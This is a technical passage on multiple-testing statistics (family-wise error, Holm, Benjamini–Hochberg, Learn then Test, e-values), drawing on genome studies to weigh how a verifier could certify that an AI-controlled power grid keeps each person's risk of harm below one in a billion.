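
### From an estimate to a certificate

Researchers have already estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, the per-person limit used for the nobody-harmed guarantee. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained altered copies of two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, to estimate the probabilities of more than 300 events. In the tests that were easiest to verify, where probabilities were between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting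 for training.

Once the altered copy of the smaller model was ready, each estimate needed only 128 answers. For events with probability below 10⁻⁷, about one estimate in 20 was still wrong by a factor of roughly 16 or more.

These results fall short of a certificate at one in a billion mainly because they lack a comparable upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues' proofs of safety use a threshold of 10%, which is 100 million times too high.

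Taking the median of many estimates doesn't close this gap, because the estimates all miss any kind of harm that the altered model never produces. Yang and colleagues could measure their error rate only because they had reliable reference probabilities for their events, and a verifier has no such probabilities for a new person's harm.

Plain sampling from the original model does give a valid upper bound, but at this limit it needs 20.7 billion harmless answers for each person, which is more than eight days of ChatGPT's traffic.

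## Genome studies: family-wise error against false discovery

Geneticists face the same problem as the verifier, but with DNA variants instead of people. A genome-wide association study uses DNA from thousands of people to test hundreds of thousands or millions of common variants for a link to a disease or a trait such as height. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if the variant is unrelated to the trait. Many fields accept p-values below 5%, but at that threshold, testing a million unrelated variants would produce about 50,000 false findings.

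The usual significance threshold in genetics is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces it to a proposal to test both forms of five variants in each of 100,000 genes. The gene count is obsolete, but the threshold remained in use because a later calculation gave nearly the same answer. The HapMap project, which catalogued common variants, found that testing the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests. That makes 900,000 tests for a genome of three billion letters, and a threshold of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

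The threshold keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding, to 5%. The equivalent for people's harm limits is the simultaneous guarantee. One reason geneticists were so strict is that earlier studies of hand-picked genes had reported many links that nobody could replicate (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*).

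### Counting correlated tests

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of neighbours give similar results. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would produce the same chance of a false finding. In *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*, 7.5 million variants count as 431,896 tests, which relaxes the threshold to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Including rare variants raises the effective number, because they are less correlated with their neighbours. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* includes them and uses a threshold of 7.17 × 10⁻⁹, equivalent to about seven million tests.

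Geneticists disagree about which tests to count. The telomere study corrects only for the variants in its own data. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue for counting the whole genome, because measuring fewer variants on a chip does not make any one of them more likely to matter.

The most direct way to allow for correlation is to resample the maximum statistic, meaning the strongest result among all the tests:

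1. The researcher shuffles the trait values among the participants. No variant then has a real link to the trait, but the variants keep their correlations with each other.
2. The researcher tests every variant and records the strongest result.
3. After hundreds or thousands of shuffles, the researcher sets the threshold at the level that the strongest result beats in only 5% of them.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto randomly labelled half of about 3,000 British participants as patients, and repeated this 10,000 times. The 359,491 variants behaved like 227,838 independent tests. Extrapolating to every common variant in the genome gave about 693,000 tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. A quicker formula based on the correlations alone gave only 33,279 tests for the same data, which would have allowed far too many false findings.

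Shuffling causes a problem when some participants are related, because it also breaks the link between relatedness and the trait. *Population-aware permutation-based significance thresholds for genome-wide association studies* (John, Korte and colleagues, 2024) presents software that preserves this link. Applied to 86 traits in 615 wild sunflowers, the software found dozens of new associations and removed several that were probably false.

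A verifier can't easily copy this method. Shuffling works because it creates data in which no variant matters. The verifier would need data in which everyone is exactly at the harm limit, with the same overlaps between their harms, and shuffling a safe action's runs can't produce that. The saving would also be modest. If ten million people behaved like a million independent ones, the test would need 18.4 million runs instead of 20.7 million.

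### Holm's method

Holm's method improves on equal division without assuming anything about dependence. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with δ/N, as equal division does. If that one passes, it compares the next with δ/(N − 1), then the next with δ/(N − 2), and so on until one fails.

For the grid, the hypothesis under test is "this person is over the limit". The p-value is the chance that someone exactly at the limit would have as few harmful runs as this person did, so a small p-value is evidence that the person is safe. Suppose D people are over the limit. At most N − D others can pass before any of them does, so the first of the D to pass must have a p-value of at most δ/D. By the union bound, the chance that any of the D people has a p-value that small is at most δ.

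Holm's method changes nothing under the zero-harm rule, because everyone with a clean record has the same p-value, which must be at most δ/N before anybody passes. The method helps a great deal once the verifier allows some harmful runs. The test of 43.6 million runs, which allowed ten harmful runs per person, left about 54,000 people uncertified when everyone was at a tenth of the limit. Under Holm's method, once the others are certified, the error allowance for those 54,000 rises from one in a billion to about one in five million. Anyone with up to 14 harmful runs then passes, which leaves about 500 people and loosens the allowance again. If harms are independent, the whole region almost certainly passes with 43.6 million runs, compared with the 75.2 million needed to pass everybody with a single cut-off.

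### The false discovery rate

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a different guarantee. If a study reports R findings and V of them are false, the false share is V/R, or zero if there are no findings. The false discovery rate is the average of that share over repetitions of the study. When every finding would be false, this rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is the same or lower, so controlling it is usually easier.

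Their procedure, for m tests and a permitted rate q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with iq/m. It finds the largest i that meets its threshold and accepts that finding and everything above it in the list. Here it is for ten tests with q = 5%, alongside Holm's thresholds:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
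| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.1200 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3100 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5800 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9000 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Equal division compares every p-value with 0.005 and accepts one finding. Holm's method accepts two. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, because the fifth row is the last row that meets its threshold. This includes the fourth finding, although it misses its own threshold.

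The procedure uses the highest p-value cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false findings among those accepted within 5%. Accepting every p-value up to 0.023 would produce at most 0.23 false findings on average from ten tests, which is 4.6% of the five findings accepted. Raising the cut-off to 0.041 would admit a sixth finding but increase the estimated false share to 6.8%.

The difference can affect medical conclusions. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. The claim of fewer deaths fails under equal division, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0033, but passes under the new procedure, where the limit for the fourth smallest is 0.013.

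### When the tests depend on each other

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, if a p-value that ought to be unremarkable comes out small by luck, that must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. For any other dependence, they divide q by

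1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and the corrected procedure accepts only the first finding in the table. For ten million tests the sum is 16.7. When every finding is false, the full correction is necessary only under a kind of dependence that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre". *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes how many true findings such a cautious method can miss.

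Sharing data between tests sometimes guarantees positive dependence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example from machine learning, in which a program looks for unusual cases by comparing each new case with the same reference set. An unlucky reference set shifts all the p-values in the same direction, and the uncorrected procedure remains valid.

Sharing simulated runs doesn't guarantee this for the grid. A storm that harms Ana and her neighbours creates positive dependence, but an operator may cut off Ana's street to keep Ben's supplied, which creates negative dependence. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a guarantee without the logarithmic correction for some cases of negative dependence, and describes it as a first step towards tighter bounds. A real network would mix both kinds of dependence, so a careful verifier would apply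 the correction.

### Which error rate geneticists use

Researchers who report links between variants and traits mostly use the family-wise threshold, while those who look for variants that alter gene activity normally use Benjamini–Hochberg. Chen and colleagues relate the choice to how the findings will be used. If each finding leads to an expensive experiment, such as breeding a genetically altered animal, a false one wastes a lot of money. If the findings go into an analysis of which groups of genes are involved, a few false ones hardly change the result.

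They compared the two rules by applying them to older studies and checking the results against much larger later ones. In data on the height of 133,653 people, the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold found 157 true regions of the genome and no false ones. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% found 351 true regions and two false ones, more than twice as many true regions from the same data. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction found 197 true regions and no false ones. In a cholesterol study of 19,840 people, the gain was much smaller, from 14 true regions to 16, with three false ones.

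The false discovery rate is awkward to use in genome studies because neighbouring variants are correlated. A real link can show up in dozens of them, which inflates the count of true findings and lowers the proportion of findings that are false. Chen and colleagues therefore group the variants into regions and test only the strongest in each. Even so, in their simulations this method controlled the actual proportion of false findings poorly when the target was 1% or 3%.

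Some studies use both error rates. *Increased burden of ultra-rare structural variants localizing to boundaries of topologically associated domains in schizophrenia* applies a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ to individual common variants and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to smaller sets of tests on rare ones.

### People instead of variants

For the grid, a false discovery is a wrongly certified person. If R people have a clean record after n runs, Benjamini–Hochberg certifies them all as long as their shared p-value, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is at most Rδ/N. The number of runs is therefore

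n ≈ ln(N / (Rδ)) / ε.

If nearly everyone passes, the number who pass, R, is close to the population, N, and the two cancel out. Each person's test then takes 4.6 million runs, the same as if only one person were tested. The correction for arbitrary dependence raises this to 7.4 million, compared with 20.7 million under family-wise control.

The saving in runs is smaller if fewer people pass. The uncorrected procedure needs 5.3 million runs if half the region passes and 9.2 million if 1% passes. In genome studies, few variants usually pass, since most have nothing to do with any given trait. A verifier expects most people to be safe, and controlling the false discovery rate saves the most runs in that case.

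If the test also has to pass people at a tenth of the limit, the saving is a little under fourfold, from 43.6 million runs to about 11.6 million with four harmful runs allowed. This is close to the 4.5-fold saving under the zero-harm rule.

### What a 1% rate can hide

A 1% false discovery rate permits 100,000 wrong names on a list of ten million. The procedure will usually produce far fewer, because by Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem the rate is at most 1% multiplied by the share of people who are over the limit. Suppose 100,000 people are just over it. Each has about a 1% chance of passing a test of 4.6 million runs, so the list has about 1,000 wrong names on average, or 0.01% of the list.

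The average number of errors is a poor guide to how they are spread across lists. If the 100,000 people's harms are independent, nearly every list contains about 1,000 of these people. If one faulty substation endangers them all at once, 99 lists in 100 contain none of them, and the other contains all 100,000, all in the same district.

The people who pass wrongly are mostly only slightly over the limit. A person at twice the limit passes a test of 4.6 million runs about once in 10,000 attempts, and a person at ten times the limit practically never does. This protection against passing people far over the limit comes from the length of each person's test, and controlling the false discovery rate does not guarantee it by itself.

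A low false discovery rate for the whole list also doesn't guarantee a low rate within each part of it. Suppose all 10,000 ventilator users are just over the limit, with independent harms, and nobody else is in any danger. The millions of safe people on the list make the threshold looser for everyone, including the ventilator users, who most need a strict one. About 100 ventilator users will then pass by luck. They make up 0.001% of the whole list, but every ventilator user on it is there wrongly.

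Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the false discovery rate for screening, such as testing chemicals for possible drugs, where a later stage removes the false leads. They keep family-wise control for conclusions that a single error can spoil. A safety certificate has no later stage to catch errors, and Ana relies on her own entry, whatever the average accuracy of the list. Controlling only the false discovery rate for the grid would save about five processor-years, or less than five hours on ten thousand processors, which is too little to justify giving up family-wise control.

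The saving matters much more when each trial uses a scarce resource. The height study would have needed many more participants to find those extra regions under the strict threshold. Certifying ten million different requests to a language model would take 227 years of ChatGPT's traffic under family-wise control and about 50 years under Benjamini–Hochberg. For a medical device, a 4.5-fold saving could reduce the patient records needed from nine years to two. A regulator might accept the weaker guarantee for such a device, provided that nobody tells patients it describes their own risk.

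### Promises in between

Several other error rates fall between these two, and Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) list the main ones in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*. One is the probability of k or more false findings. To keep it within δ, the verifier tests each person with an error allowance of kδ/N. The average number of wrong names is then at most kδ, so the count reaches k at most a fraction δ of the time. With k = 10, which tolerates nine wrong names, the zero-harm rule needs about 18.4 million runs, only 2.3 million fewer than with k = 1.

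Another option is to bound the share of wrong names on the list with high probability, instead of on average. Suppose nearly everyone passes, so that 1% of the list is about 100,000 names. Setting k = 100,000 makes the allowance one in 10,000 per person, and the test takes 9.2 million runs. This holds for any dependence between the tests. It also rules out a procedure whose list is perfect half the time and has 2% wrong names the other half, which a 1% false discovery rate allows.

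| Promise about the list | Runs under the zero-harm rule |
|---|---|
| 99% sure of no wrong names | 20.7 million |
| 99% sure of fewer than 10 | 18.4 million |
| At most one wrong name on average | 16.1 million |
| 99% sure of fewer than 100,000 | 9.2 million |
| False share at most 1% on average, any dependence | 7.4 million |
| False share at most 1% on average, positive dependence | 4.6 million |

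The last two rows assume that nearly everyone passes.

Controlling the false discovery rate separately in each group deals with the ventilator users more directly. If the verifier runs Benjamini–Hochberg on those 10,000 people alone, the 100 with clean records need a p-value of at most 0.01%. Theirs is 1%, so none passes. If the whole group had been safe, nearly all of its members could have passed in the usual 4.6 million runs. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that controlling the rate in each group also controls it overall, as long as the groups are large and each contains some true findings.

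The verifier has to define the groups before the runs begin and avoid making them very small. With one person per group, the method reduces to a 1% test for each person, with no correction for the number of tests.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies family-wise control to the tuning of AI systems. Many systems have an adjustable setting, such as how confident an image labeller must be before it attaches a label. For each candidate setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above a chosen limit, which has the same form as "this person is over the limit". A setting passes if the test rejects this hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is within the limit, so the developer can choose any of them, even by looking at the same data again.

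That freedom is why a false discovery rate wouldn't be enough. The developer will use only one setting, often the one that performs best in other ways, and that setting could be the one wrong entry.

Equal division is wasteful when there are many settings, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also use fixed sequence testing. The developer puts the settings in order in advance, tests each one at the full error rate δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can make a mistake only if it passes the first bad setting in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. A more general version divides the error allowance among the settings and, when one passes, transfers its share to related settings.

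Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, adapted this to language models that save computation by skipping layers or ignoring some of the text. They use part of the data to find and order promising combinations of settings, then test them in that order on the rest. A combination that has to meet several limits must pass the test for each, as in Berger's fabric inspection.

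Fixed sequence testing could also work for the grid. The verifier would use preliminary runs to order people from least to most endangered, then apply the single verdict's test in that order, with 30.6 million runs and 18 harmful runs allowed. If everyone is at a tenth of the limit, all ten million pass with 99% probability. If the woman on the ventilator is last and fails, the other 9,999,999 remain certified, and the chance that anyone is wrongly certified is still 1%. However, one unexpected failure near the start would leave everyone after it uncertified.

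### E-values

Much of the work since 2025 replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative score that averages at most one when the hypothesis under test is true. Under that hypothesis, a score of 100 or more occurs at most 1% of the time, so the verifier can certify anyone whose score reaches 100.

A person's score could start at one, grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) with each harmless run and drop to zero after a harmful one. For someone whose harm rate is at or over the limit, the average score never rises above one. With no harmful runs, the score reaches 100 after 4.6 million runs, the same number as under the zero-harm rule.

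A gentler version multiplies the score by 0.1 after a harmful run and grows slightly more slowly otherwise. It needs 5.1 million runs to reach 100 if none are harmful, and another 2.6 million for each harmful run. The verifier can check the score as often as it likes and stop whenever a person's score reaches 100 without raising the 1% error rate, whereas each extra check of an ordinary test adds to the error.

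The drawback of this flexibility is that e-values can be much weaker than the best p-values when the sample size is fixed, as Hartog and Lei (2026) warn in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. With ten harmful runs, the gentler score takes 30.7 million runs to reach 100, compared with 20.1 million for the ordinary test.

Xu and colleagues prove that every method of controlling the false discovery rate is a special case of one general procedure built from e-values. Writing an old method in that form sometimes shows that it could make more discoveries within the same error limit. Their improved version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli method never makes fewer discoveries than the original, and on a standard set of 7,128 genes it makes 648 instead of 617. It also lets researchers switch from the false discovery rate to family-wise control after seeing the results, if the list they report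 is small enough.

Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, did the same for Benjamini–Hochberg. The gain is largest when most findings are true, as they would be for the grid. On one set of 4,919 tests, the new procedure raises the number of discoveries from 1,340 to 1,412.

This improvement has a drawback for safety certificates. The original procedure never accepts a finding whose p-value is above the permitted rate, but Goeman's can. In one of Goeman's examples, the new procedure accepts six of seven findings where the original accepts two, and the sixth has a p-value nearly twice the permitted rate. A verifier using it could certify Ana on weaker evidence than a test of her alone would require, because her neighbours' results were strong.

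E-values are more promising for family-wise control of the grid. Hartog and Lei study a version of Holm's method that certifies Ana only if the average score is at least 100 in every group of people that includes her. If nobody in the region has a harmful run, everyone's score reaches 100 after 4.6 million runs, the same number needed for a single verdict, and everyone passes. If 10,000 people have failed with a score of zero, the group with the lowest average is Ana and those 10,000, so her own score has to reach about a million, which takes 13.8 million runs.

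The number of runs therefore depends on how many people fail, not on the 9,990,000 who pass. The resulting list still has at most a 1% chance of containing any wrong name, however the harms overlap, and it takes a third fewer runs than dividing the error allowance by ten million. But the saving depends on the rest of the region being very safe. If everyone were at a tenth of the limit, millions of people would have a harmful run, and almost all of the saving would disappear.
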